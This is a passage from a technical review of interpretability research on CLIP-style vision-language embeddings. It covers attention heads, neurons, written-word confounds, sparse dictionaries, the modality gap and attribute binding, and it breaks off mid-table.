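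*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) notes that TextSpan returns captions without naming a concept, and proposes a Concept Consistency Score to measure how well a head's captions match an assigned label. The score makes labelling more systematic, but a head whose captions are all about colour may still affect other concepts, which only an intervention would reveal.

### Neurons in vision transformers

Transformers also have neurons, inside their MLPs, but their direct contributions to the embedding are negligible. Removing neurons is also uninformative, because many carry the same information and later layers can compensate. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) instead measured a neuron's effect on the embedding through all the later attention heads.

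In CLIP's ViT-B/32, this effect was large for fewer than 2% of images per neuron. Replacing each neuron's effect with its average plus a multiple of one fixed direction, for all the neurons of a layer at once, hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. In layer 9, however, the first principal component explained only 48% of the variance of a neuron's effect. Classification accuracy is a lenient test, as it is for linear probes, because half of the variation can be lost without changing many answers.

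These directions seldom correspond to a single concept. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each one as a sum of a few caption embeddings and found that some combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They then generated pictures containing concepts that shared neurons with a wrong class, and some of these pictures misled CLIP. So the combinations are a property of the network and not just of the captions used to describe it.

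### Pairing neurons with heads in residual networks

The decomposition by layers fails for CLIP's residual networks, because a ReLU follows each addition. The final attention-pooling layer can still be decomposed. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the embedding as a sum over pairs of one neuron in the last convolutional layer and one pooling head. The pair of neuron n and head h contributes

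(Σᵢ a(i, h) · x(i, n)) · w(n, h),

where x(i, n) is the neuron's activation at position i, a(i, h) is the head's attention weight there, and w(n, h) is a fixed vector.

Bu and Gandelsman report that a single direction can approximate each pair's contribution. For ResNet-50x16, using one direction per pair gave 70.7% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the original network. This follows from the formula, because the sum in brackets is a single number and so every contribution is a multiple of w(n, h).

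Their result for whole neurons is more informative. A neuron acts through 48 heads, and if all of them had the same attention weights, its total contribution would also have a fixed direction. Accuracy was 66.9% with one direction per neuron and 70.0% with four. The heads must therefore weight positions differently, but one direction per neuron is a reasonable approximation. Goh and colleagues made a similar approximation when they treated attention pooling as linear, which is exact only if all regions of the image have the same activations.

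Splitting neurons into neuron-head pairs sometimes separates finer concepts. One neuron responds to butterflies, and its pair with head 21 responds most strongly to butterflies on clothing. The automatic word labels did not reflect this distinction, since the pair's main word was "butterfly" and none of its 64 words referred to clothing. Bu and Gandelsman noticed it by looking at the images. They also found that many pairs were still polysemantic.

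Labels for simple concepts can still be useful. Bu and Gandelsman took the five pairs closest to the word "yellow" and measured their share of each embedding in a dataset of car photographs. This share had a correlation of 0.85 with whether the car was yellow. For "convertible", the correlation was 0.71.

Mean-ablating all but the most active 20% of pairs lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 5 points, so the embedding depends mainly on a minority of pairs. Representing a single concept may still require many pairs. When Bu and Gandelsman used pairs to segment images, the overlap score was 26.2% with 20,000 pairs per class and 20.0% with 100. MaskCLIP, an earlier method, scored 22.8% on the same network.

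### Written words as a confound

The Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider" as well as to spiders, so a concept direction may partly measure written text. The counting head in ViT-L/14 has the same ambiguity, since its captions include both "six subjects" and "the number fifteen". Written text can strongly affect the model's output. When Goh and colleagues placed the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, the model gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

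In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested colour with the Stroop task, a psychological test in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. They rendered ten colour words in ten inks, giving 90 images in which word and ink conflict. They then compared each image's embedding from CLIP's ViT-B/32 with the text embeddings of two bare colour words, the one written in the image and the one naming the ink. In 87 of the 90, the image embedding was closer to the written word.

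Asking about the ink helped only a little. With captions such as "The text is written in red color", CLIP scored the true ink colour highest in 20% of the conflicting images, and SigLIP 2 did so in 5.6%. When the image showed a scrambled non-word such as "GRIV", CLIP's answer matched the ink 78% of the time. The ink colour is therefore present in the embedding, but a readable colour word outweighs it.

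This failure is compatible with additive embeddings, in which the written word RED and red ink each add separately to the score of the caption "red". If the word adds more than the ink, the caption that matches the word scores higher whenever the two conflict, even though a probe trained on all the combinations could identify the ink color perfectly.

Teker and colleagues found evidence of such an imbalance. Their vectors for changing the word were 2.1 times as long as those for changing the ink. Adding a word vector always made the target word's caption score higher than the original's, but adding an ink vector did the same for ink captions in only 37% of cases. They acknowledge that their method may underestimate colour because it keeps only the coordinates that vary least within a concept. They also describe the averaging in two incompatible ways. One uses only images where word and ink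 agree, so it couldn't separate the two. Their 100 images form a complete grid, so an additive decomposition would give the shares of word, ink and interaction. An additive fit to random vectors would have an R² of 0.18 on this grid.

The 87 out of 90 result comes from images that contain only a word. The bias is weaker in realistic pictures. In a generated image of a green sign reading "STOP", the caption for the colour scored higher than the caption for the word, but for a red "EXIT" sign, the caption for the word scored higher.

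In transformers, the effect of writing in an image is concentrated in certain attention heads. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located these heads in five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. They used a learned dictionary to split each late head's output into many small units, then gave each unit two scores. The clarity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, which is low when the images have only some writing in common. The text attribution score measures how much of a unit's activation on images with added text comes from the patches containing that text. The two scores mostly identified the same heads in the last fifth of the layers.

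Liu and colleagues then blocked attention from the class token to the image patches in these heads. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Heads suppressed | Ordinary photographs | Objects with misleading text ("Disentangling" benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 45.6% |
| Chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 82.4% |
| Chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 75.8% |

Recognising objects and reading words thus depend on largely separate heads. Images that share only a colour or a texture can also look unrelated, so low clarity is not specific to writing. This may be why choosing heads by clarity reduced accuracy slightly more on ordinary photographs.

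Rendered shapes without text avoid the confound, but web photographs often contain signs, labels and logos. Suppressing the word-reading heads before estimating factor vectors from these photographs would show how much of a "red" or "old" direction comes from written words in the images.

### What can be compared between the architectures

A transformer's embedding is a sum of contributions from all its layers, mostly from attention heads in the last few, while only the final stage of a residual network can be decomposed this way. Neurons in that stage act on the embedding through a single attention layer, whereas most of a transformer's neurons act through several. Written words affect both architectures, so multimodal neurons are not evidence of another difference between the two.

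The experiments on whether a neuron has one direction look comparable but are not:

| | ResNet-50x16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons replaced | all neurons in the last convolutional layer | all neurons in one MLP layer |
| Part of the embedding affected | all of it | only those neurons' effects through later heads |
| Accuracy with one direction per neuron | falls from 70.7% to 66.9% | hardly changes |

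Bu and Gandelsman treat this as a difference between the architectures. But the approximation changes much less of the transformer's embedding than of the residual network's, so the transformer's loss should be smaller even if the neurons in both behave alike.

Head labels are also hard to compare between the two architectures. The labels for ViT-L/14 were chosen from a pool of sentences written to describe images, and those for ResNet-50x16 from a pool of common English words. The ResNet labels were less clear, and one head received "slr", "vantage" and "jetta". Common words also worked less well for the transformer, so some of the difference in clarity must come from the pool. The training data differed too, since the transformer was an OpenCLIP model and the residual network was OpenAI's.

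The share of neurons judged interpretable also depends on the method. Goh and colleagues called 76% of their residual-network neurons interpretable after looking at images, while the finding that transformer neurons are polysemantic came from sums of caption embeddings. Segmentation scores come from datasets and methods too different to allow a comparison of the architectures. Tests of rank axes for age and crowd size found little difference between them.

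Researchers could compare the two architectures more fairly by training a residual network and a transformer on the same image-text pairs, with the same attention-pooling layer at the end. SigLIP 2 already has such a layer. They could then label neuron-head pairs in that layer using the same pool of captions for both models, and remove an equal number from each.

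## Directions found without labels by sparse dictionaries

Unlike factor vectors, a sparse dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to list. The researcher first finds the atoms and then works out what they mean.

### A dictionary made of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoided the last step by using words as atoms. They took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from LAION-400M captions, dropped near-duplicates, and embedded the rest with CLIP's text encoder. To reduce the modality gap, they centred the image and word embeddings separately, then rescaled them to length one. For an image embedding v and a matrix C with one column per word, SpLiCE finds the non-negative weights w that minimise

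‖Cw − v‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total weight. At the minimum of this objective, a word with zero weight has a dot product of at most λ with the unexplained remainder v − Cw, so weakly related words get a weight of exactly zero. Typically, 5 to 20 words per image have nonzero weights. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

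The method assumes that embeddings are linear in the concepts. To test this, two photographs were placed in opposite corners of a blank image, and the embedding of the combined image was fitted as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The average weights were 0.45 to 0.48 for ImageNet photographs, and the fitted sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the true embedding. Because image embeddings have an average cosine of about 0.3 with one another, the summed embeddings of two unrelated images would reach only about 0.37. The result therefore supports the assumption, although the fit leaves 42% of the squared length unexplained.

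When SpLiCE represented each image with 20 to 35 words, zero-shot accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on a dataset of scenes and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, a dataset of everyday objects. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in portraits lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. SpLiCE also revealed a bias in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small labelled images. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common words for the class "woman", and at least 70 of the class's 600 images showed women in swimwear or underwear.

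The reconstruction was poor. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed and original embeddings was often no higher with the words than with 15,000 random vectors, even though the words gave far more accurate classification. Bhalla and colleagues are too generous in suggesting that the words capture the meaning of an image and miss only "non-semantic" noise, since linear probes extract more information from CLIP's embeddings than captions do. Some of what the words miss is probably visual information that people seldom describe.

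### Words that replace one another

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, later tested whether a word's weight shows that the concept is present. They applied SpLiCE to 3,982 object photographs labelled by a multimodal language model, and looked at 174 concepts that have their own word in SpLiCE's vocabulary. On average, the word had zero weight in 92.7% of the images that showed the concept, and 41 of the words had zero weight in every such image. For one photograph of a tiger, SpLiCE gave weight to "tiger", "snowy", "threatened" and "wildlife", but not to "animal".

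The score is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher weight than an image without it, counting ties as half. SpLiCE scored 0.536, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the 92.7% of images with the concept that got zero weight for its word. Even if no image without the concept got any weight, the score would be 0.073 + 0.927/2, which is also about 0.536. A positive weight is therefore fairly good evidence that the concept is present, but a zero is almost no evidence that it is absent. Directions computed from labelled group averages scored 0.907, though on a larger and newer encoder, SigLIP 2.

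Zhou and Gerych then trained small networks on top of the frozen SigLIP 2 encoders to make 256 concept directions more orthogonal while still matching images with captions. The typical cosine between directions fell from 0.171 to 0.057, about the level of random directions in 256 dimensions. Part of this drop comes from better estimation, since regressing on all labels at once gave 0.111 without any orthogonality training. After this training, adding the directions of ten attributes put the right image among the top five of 278 in 73% of cases, up from 57%, and ordinary image-text retrieval stayed at 97%. Matching images to captions evidently allows a more additive geometry than training normally produces, as the mathematical analysis of the contrastive loss suggests.

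### Dictionaries learned by an autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its atoms from the embeddings. For an embedding a, it computes

z = Π(Wa + b) and reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where the vectors d are the atoms, z holds their activations, and Π is a rule that sets most activations to zero. Training adjusts W, b and the atoms to minimise the squared error. The simplest rule, ReLU, removes only negative values. TopK keeps the k largest, so with k = 2 it turns (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4) into (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0). BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, which allows a complicated image to use more atoms than a simple one. The usual measure of success is R², calculated as for the additive fit but with the autoencoder's reconstruction as the prediction.

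Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by generating its input piece by piece. For each model they used 600,000 embeddings of everyday photographs and human-written captions from the COCO dataset. They compared five ways of learning a dictionary and chose BatchTopK, which had slightly better R² than the others for the same number of active atoms.

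To test whether the atoms depend on random initialization, researchers trained five autoencoders with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, using different starting weights. They then paired the atoms of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity between partners, which reached only 0.16. But among the 512 atoms that carried about 99% of the total activation, the average was 0.92. These 512 atoms account for most of the 0.16, so the other 3,584 have an average similarity of no more than about 0.05 between runs.

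The stable atoms represent common concepts such as "red" or "two women". An atom for yaks has little total activation, even if it detects them accurately, because yaks are rare in the data. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that such rarely active atoms were often coherent but did not reappear reliably. Changing the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5 left the most active atoms largely the same.

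It is necessary to check that a sparse dictionary finds the same directions each time, but this stability shows only that the data and the method together determine the directions. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, whether or not they correspond to concepts.

### Atoms for images and atoms for captions

Most atoms in these dictionaries are active only for images or only for captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues scored each atom by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. An atom scores 1 if only images activate it, 0 if only captions do, and 0.5 if both activate it equally. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, and atoms at these extremes accounted for almost all the activation.

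Single-modality atoms are surprising in models that place matching images and captions close together. Some of the most active ones point along the modality gap, but many are almost at right angles to it, so projecting embeddings onto them hardly separates images from captions.

Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity rule, which keeps only the largest atom scores for each input. A small difference between the modalities can therefore make an atom active for one and inactive for the other. Suppose dog photographs score 0.6 on a "dog" atom and captions about dogs score 0.4. If an atom must score at least 0.5 to be kept, only the photographs activate it, and the autoencoder has to represent the captions with other atoms.

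Image atoms and caption atoms can still correspond to one another. Papadimitriou and colleagues score each pair by multiplying their cosine similarity by how strongly they are active together in matching images and captions. An image atom for surfboards, for example, has high scores with a group of caption atoms.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes the same "split-dictionary" problem and proposes an autoencoder that gives matching images and captions more similar codes. It is therefore unclear whether the split comes from the embeddings or the autoencoder, and a second group of researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Papadimitriou and colleagues.

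### A penalty in favour of shared atoms

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from the assumption that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both. They add a small term to the autoencoder's loss to encourage this:

loss = reconstruction error − β · (average cosine between the code of an image and the code of its own caption),

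with β around 0.0001. The added term is stronger than the assumption. Two atoms could have equal average activation in images and captions without ever being active for the same pair, but the term rewards only agreement within pairs. It therefore tells the autoencoder which caption belongs to which image, information that an ordinary autoencoder does not receive.

The first test used artificial embeddings, each built from 20 active atoms of a known dictionary. When the shared atoms had exactly the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 for matching the true pattern of activations, and the penalised one scored 0.52. When the directions differed between modalities, both scored about 0.82, so the penalty did not create false shared atoms. R² was at least 0.99 in every experiment, including the one where the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29.

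They then trained both versions on a million LAION embeddings from each of six encoders. They enforced sparsity with matching pursuit, which picks the atom most similar to the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder until it has used 20 atoms. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary autoencoder first, then the penalised one. The middle column gives the ratio of image-text similarity due to shared atoms to that due to single-modality atoms. The last column gives the drop in retrieval recall after removing the single-modality atoms.

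| Encoder | R² | Shared ÷ single-modality | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 / 0.837 | 0.33 / 4.23 | 0.224 / 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 / 0.787 | 1.57 / 4.09 | 0.039 / 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 / 0.742 | 4.07 / 16.0 | 0.037 / 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755 / 0.747 | 8.74 / 16.6 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 / 0.784 | 1.37 / 2.18 | 0.023 / 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.884 / 0.885 | 0.71 / 1.48 | 0.007 / −0.006 |

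The table doesn't fully support Dhimoïla and colleagues' conclusion that shared atoms carry the entire alignment between images and text and that single-modality atoms fully explain the modality gap. In SigLIP 2, the ratio of 1.48 means that about 40% of the similarity comes from single-modality atoms. Removing these atoms doesn't lower recall, probably because they add nearly the same amount to every pair and so don't affect the ranking. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, however, removing them lowers recall even with the penalty.

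Removing the single-modality atoms also made image and caption embeddings overlap almost completely. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured this overlap using the distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest image. The usual method for closing the gap between the two groups, which shifts the image and caption means to their midpoint, left the groups clearly separate and made retrieval worse.

They also give a condition under which removal can't change the ranking. Write an image embedding as p + s and a caption embedding as q + r, where s and r contain the shared content and p and q the modality-specific content. The dot product is

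(p + s)·(q + r) = p·q + p·r + s·q + s·r.

If modality-specific content is orthogonal to shared content, and p is orthogonal to q, only s·r remains. Most of the models lose little recall, which suggests that this is roughly true of them.

Another test used vector arithmetic, such as adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to that of a ruby photograph to get a sapphire. The sum also contains text-specific components, so it doesn't resemble any real image embedding. Adding only the caption's shared atoms lowered a measure of this mismatch from 0.86–0.99 to 0.61–0.77 across the six encoders. This did not worsen retrieval on FashionIQ, a benchmark whose captions describe changes to a garment.

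### Finding shared atoms or selecting them

The penalty selects one dictionary from many that reconstruct the embeddings about equally well. Using a mostly shared dictionary lowers R² by at most 0.022. This small drop is still evidence about the encoders, because forcing matching images and captions to use the same atoms should have lowered R² much more if they were only loosely correlated. The embeddings can therefore be described with mostly shared atoms, but this does not show that the encoder itself uses them.

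The rise in the middle column is weak evidence, since the penalty directly rewards matching codes. The removal test is more independent, and the ordinary autoencoder already does well on it, losing less than 0.04 of recall in five of the six encoders. Even without the penalty, shared atoms also contribute more than single-modality atoms in four of the six encoders. Much of the disagreement with Papadimitriou and colleagues must therefore come from other differences, such as the sparsity rule or the training data.

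Pairing each image with a random caption in the penalty would be a useful control. If many atoms still became shared, their being shared would be weak evidence about meaning. Dhimoïla and colleagues also ran their tests on reconstructed embeddings, which lack 12% to 26% of the original variance. Repeating the tests on the original embeddings, with the single-modality part subtracted, would show whether the missing variance matters.

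### Two shells away from the origin

The shape of the embedding space may explain why single-modality atoms appear. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) studied the embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/32 before the model scales them to length one. Images lie close to the surface of one ellipsoid and captions close to the surface of another, with almost nothing near either centre. The ellipsoids are tilted because the coordinates are correlated, and neither is centred on the origin. The mean image vector is 0.94 times as long as the typical distance of an image from that mean, and the ratio for captions is 1.03. The mean therefore accounts for 47% of the average squared length for images and 51% for captions.

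An autoencoder has to reproduce the large mean vectors of the image and caption embeddings. A single bias can't match two different means, so training loss is lowest with a few strong atoms that are active for nearly all images or nearly all captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues found such atoms. The means can also cause the threshold effect that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe, because an atom's score includes the dot product of its encoder weights with the mean. Unless that product is the same for both means, the atom reaches its threshold more easily in one modality. Training an autoencoder on embeddings centred separately for images and captions would show how many atoms become shared without any penalty.

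The ellipsoids also differ in shape, which may be why shifting the means doesn't close the gap. Levi and Gilboa found that just two of the 512 coordinates separate COCO images from captions perfectly. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change the contrastive loss, so something else in training must single out these coordinates.

Researchers have explained the gap between image and text embeddings in several ways, including the narrow cones that embeddings occupy, the dynamics of contrastive training and mismatched pairs in the training data. Levi and Gilboa propose that the gap helps with uncertainty. A caption such as "a picture of some food on a plate" fits many photographs, so placing its embedding near the mean, where it is fairly similar to everything, lowers the loss. A common scene can have an unusual caption, or vice versa, so an image and its caption may need to be at different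 distances from the mean, which separate ellipsoids for images and text allow.

Moving all the image embeddings towards or away from the origin raises the loss on COCO, which is lowest near their trained position. This is the paper's main evidence that the gap between image and text embeddings is useful, but we would expect the same result from any trained model, because the rest of the embedding has adapted to that position. Comparing models trained with and without a gap would be a better test.

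### Regions around prototypes

All these methods assume that a concept is a direction and that a vector further along it has more of the concept. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose instead that concepts are regions around prototypes. A patch might be near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures, and its vector would be the sum of these three positions.

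The Minkowski representation hypothesis is that a network's activations fill Minkowski sums of convex sets, with only a few sets in use for any one input. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point that is the sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For example, if one set is a triangle whose corners represent the concepts "circle", "square" and "triangle", and the other is a line segment from "red" to "blue", their sum is a prism whose six corners represent the six coloured shapes.

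An additive decomposition gives exactly the corners of the prism, so the two accounts give the same result for pure combinations such as a red square. They differ about what lies between and beyond the corners. In the region account, an activation can be a mixture of red and blue, but it cannot be redder than the red corner.

Fel and colleagues developed this idea while studying the image-only encoder DINOv2. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 atoms on its patch vectors and special tokens, using eight active atoms per vector, and reached an R² above 0.88. Several findings did not fit the picture of many sparse, nearly orthogonal directions:

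- Some atoms form tight clusters, and the dictionary as a whole is concentrated in fewer dimensions than random vectors would be.
- Some pairs of atoms point in opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts.
- Three atoms are active across the whole dataset and encode position in the image.
- Within one image, the patch vectors form a smooth, low-dimensional set even after the removal of position.

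Pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions are consistent with the additive account, in which any concept with two values has two opposite factor vectors. An autoencoder without negative activations needs a separate atom for each vector.

The theoretical argument is based on how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to one, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The heads' outputs are then added, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. But the vectors are computed from the image, so the hulls change from one image to the next. The argument therefore supports convex structure within each image, but it doesn't show that all images share a fixed corner for a concept such as "rabbit".

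The direct evidence is also thin. Fel and colleagues found that mixtures of ten prototypes per image reconstruct its patches at least as well as the autoencoder. But they fitted the prototypes to each image separately, while the autoencoder uses the same atoms for all of ImageNet. Ten points span nine dimensions, and nine principal components of the same image would reconstruct its patches at least as well, so the patches' low dimension is enough to explain the result. They also found that a straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the region where real vectors lie. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, so a straight line between two points in it stays inside. The finding is therefore consistent with a Minkowski sum only if different inputs use different sets of shapes, which their definition allows. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and the 2026 version of *Into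 the Rabbit Hull* presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer aren't enough to identify the shapes. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, but also of two opposite triangles. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using attention weights and earlier layers as well.

DINOv2 may be an especially favourable case, since its training objective compares images with 128,000 learned prototypes. Contrastive image-text models have no such component, and they embed each whole image as one vector. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on CLIP in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*. They whitened the embeddings, scaled them to length one and fitted 500 clusters. Each cluster's density at an embedding u is proportional to exp(κ μ·u), where μ is the cluster's centre and κ its tightness. At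 a threshold that accepts 95% of COCO images, the cluster model wrongly accepted 48% of images from unrelated categories, compared with 68% for a single Gaussian.

This shows that CLIP's embeddings are clustered, which is consistent with the additive account, since the additive embeddings of ten objects would form ten clusters. Many of the clusters also mix several concepts, such as "street, people, table". The clusters scored 0.673 and SpLiCE 0.655 on how well the extracted words match human captions, but SpLiCE uses a general vocabulary, while Yu and colleagues fitted their clusters to COCO. They also removed a cat from a generated picture by subtracting the embedding's component along a cluster centre, which treats the centre as a direction.

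Pictures of intermediate values, such as shapes that change gradually from square to circle, would test the two accounts better. Both accounts allow the intermediate embeddings to lie between the pure ones, but only the region account rules out real images beyond them. Another useful test would be to push an embedding steadily towards "red" and measure its distance from real images. The score of the caption "red" wouldn't distinguish the accounts, because the model scales embeddings to length one, so the score would level off under both.

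### Why reconstruction does not identify concepts

Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary is correct, because it measures only how much of the variance the dictionary covers, and many dictionaries can cover the same variance. On the artificial embeddings of Dhimoïla and colleagues, a largely wrong dictionary reached an R² of at least 0.99. SpLiCE reconstructs embeddings poorly, although the words it selects are usually relevant.

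Sparsity narrows the choice of dictionary, but it can favour one that hides additive structure in the embeddings. Suppose the embedding of every coloured shape is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, each of length one and at right angles to each other. A dictionary with separate atoms for "red" and "square" needs two activations of 1 to represent a red square, while one with a combined "red square" atom needs a single activation of 1.41. Both reconstruct the embedding perfectly, but the second uses fewer atoms and has a smaller total weight. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 combined atoms instead of 20 separate ones, but an autoencoder with 4,096 atoms is large enough to hold them all.

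Image sets that contain every combination of factors, such as the photographs of MPI3D, can test whether an atom represents a concept. An atom for red should be active for every red object, whatever its shape and position, and should point in nearly the same direction as the red factor vector. Subtracting the atom from the original embeddings should change the scores of colour captions but not those of shape captions. Training the same autoencoder on an untrained encoder's embeddings would show how much of this agreement comes from the pixels.

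## Images that contain several objects

A list of concept values can completely describe an image of one object. It can't do so for two objects, because a red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Binding is the term for representing which attributes belong to which object.

### Why sums lose the pairing

Suppose that a scene's embedding is the mean plus one vector for each concept value in it. The two scenes are then

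mean + u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere) and
mean + u(blue) + u(cube) + u(red) + u(sphere).

The scenes have the same terms, so their embeddings are identical. No probe of any kind could distinguish them, even if the embeddings had more dimensions.

A looser assumption is that a scene is the sum of one vector per object, such as v(red cube) + v(blue sphere). The difference between the two scenes is then

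v(red cube) + v(blue sphere) − v(blue cube) − v(red sphere).

This vector has the same form as the interaction vector in the mathematical arguments, and it is zero exactly when the four objects are additive in colour and shape. The pairings in a scene are therefore separated by the part of the single-object vectors that an additive decomposition doesn't explain. If single objects were perfectly additive, a sum of object vectors could not represent binding.

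An encoder could partly solve this problem by using different vectors for "red on the left" and "red on the right", which would give the two scenes different embeddings. But a linear probe still couldn't determine the cube's colour if the cube can be on either side. The cube is red when "red on the left" and "cube on the left" are both true or both false, and no linear classifier can compute that.

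### Captions with exchanged attributes

The usual test gives a model one image and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. In 2022 and 2023, groups including Lewis et al. and Yuksekgonul et al. reported that CLIP often fails such tests. It seemed to treat a caption as a bag of words, ignoring word order.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) confirmed this on rendered images. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of simple coloured solids, and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE, which shows pairs of coloured animals; guessing would give 50% on both. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracies of 22% for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 13% for SigLIP on CLEVR-bind, where guessing gives 25%.

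These tests compare images with captions, so they can't show whether the pairing is missing from the embeddings or is present but doesn't match between the two encoders. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on each encoder's embeddings separately. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, in scenes with two objects. The image probes were 96% accurate on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE, and the text probes were 100% accurate on both.

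The paper compares probe accuracy with random guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%. A fairer baseline is 50%, because a probe that can detect which two colours are present can guess between them. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the embeddings contain some information about the pairing even when training doesn't require it. CLIP's 96% for images is well above both figures.

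The test scenes were new, but the objects in them must all have appeared in training, because a cube probe trained without red cubes would have had no basis for predicting "red". The probes therefore generalised to new pairs of familiar objects, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar combination of colour and shape.

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a linear map for the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. With both encoders frozen, the map improved how well images were matched with captions on several benchmarks. The embeddings must therefore have already contained usable information about which attributes belong to which objects.

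In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by measuring how many bits a representation provides about which of all possible objects are in a scene. Their estimate is the entropy of the full list of objects minus the cross-entropy loss of a probe trained to predict that list. In vision transformers, the class token held less than half of the binding information, mostly in a form that requires a quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of coordinates. The patch tokens together held nearly all of it. A better probe could only raise these estimates, so the class token may hold more than they measured. The result is compatible with accurate colour probes, since naming the cube's colour requires much less information than listing every object.

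### Scenes as sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues used their reconstructions of two-object scenes to examine how CLIP stores the pairing. Each object's vector was the average embedding of all scenes that contain it. Giving each object two vectors, one for each position, raised R² on PUG:SPARE images from 0.75 to 0.84 for CLIP's ViT-B/32, and from 0.47 to 0.53 for the untrained encoder.

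The real embedding nearest to each reconstruction belonged to the right scene 93% of the time for CLIP and 25% for the untrained encoder. DINOv2, which is trained without captions, had an R² of 0.78 to 0.86, so this structure doesn't depend on captions. It also extends to CLEVR scenes with three objects, where R² was 0.72, and to realistic generated pictures of two patterned objects, such as a striped mug and a floral vase. For those pictures, the nearest of 625 embeddings was the right one 54% of the time.

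Object vectors may in turn be sums of concept vectors. The table shows how much of the variance each kind of sum explains when each position has its own vectors.

| Encoder | Sum of object vectors | Sum of concept vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Untrained, images | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CLIP, text | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Untrained, text | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

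The difference measures the part of the object vectors that depends on the particular combination. A linear probe cannot recover the pairing without this part. In CLIP, it accounts for a small share of the variance, smaller than in the untrained encoders. Training mainly strengthened the additive part.

Without position, the figures for CLIP's images are 0.75 for objects and 0.30 for concepts, a much larger gap. The 0.30 is probably too low. Position adds 0.09 to the fit of the object vectors, and it should add no more than that to the fit of the concept vectors, because any effect of where "red" appears is also an effect of where red objects appear. So the best fit for concepts without position should be at least 0.62. The averaging method may have estimated these concept vectors poorly.

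### Swapping one object for another

If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' vectors, subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube should give the embedding of the same scene with a blue cube in place of the red one. Uselis and colleagues made such swaps and checked whether the nearest real embedding belonged to the intended scene. On CLEVR, it almost always did. Object vectors taken from pictures of a single object worked nearly as well, succeeding 97% of the time.

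These figures cover only scenes in which the two objects share neither colour nor shape. Swaps worked much less well in the other scenes.

| Encoder and images | Nothing shared | Colour or shape shared |
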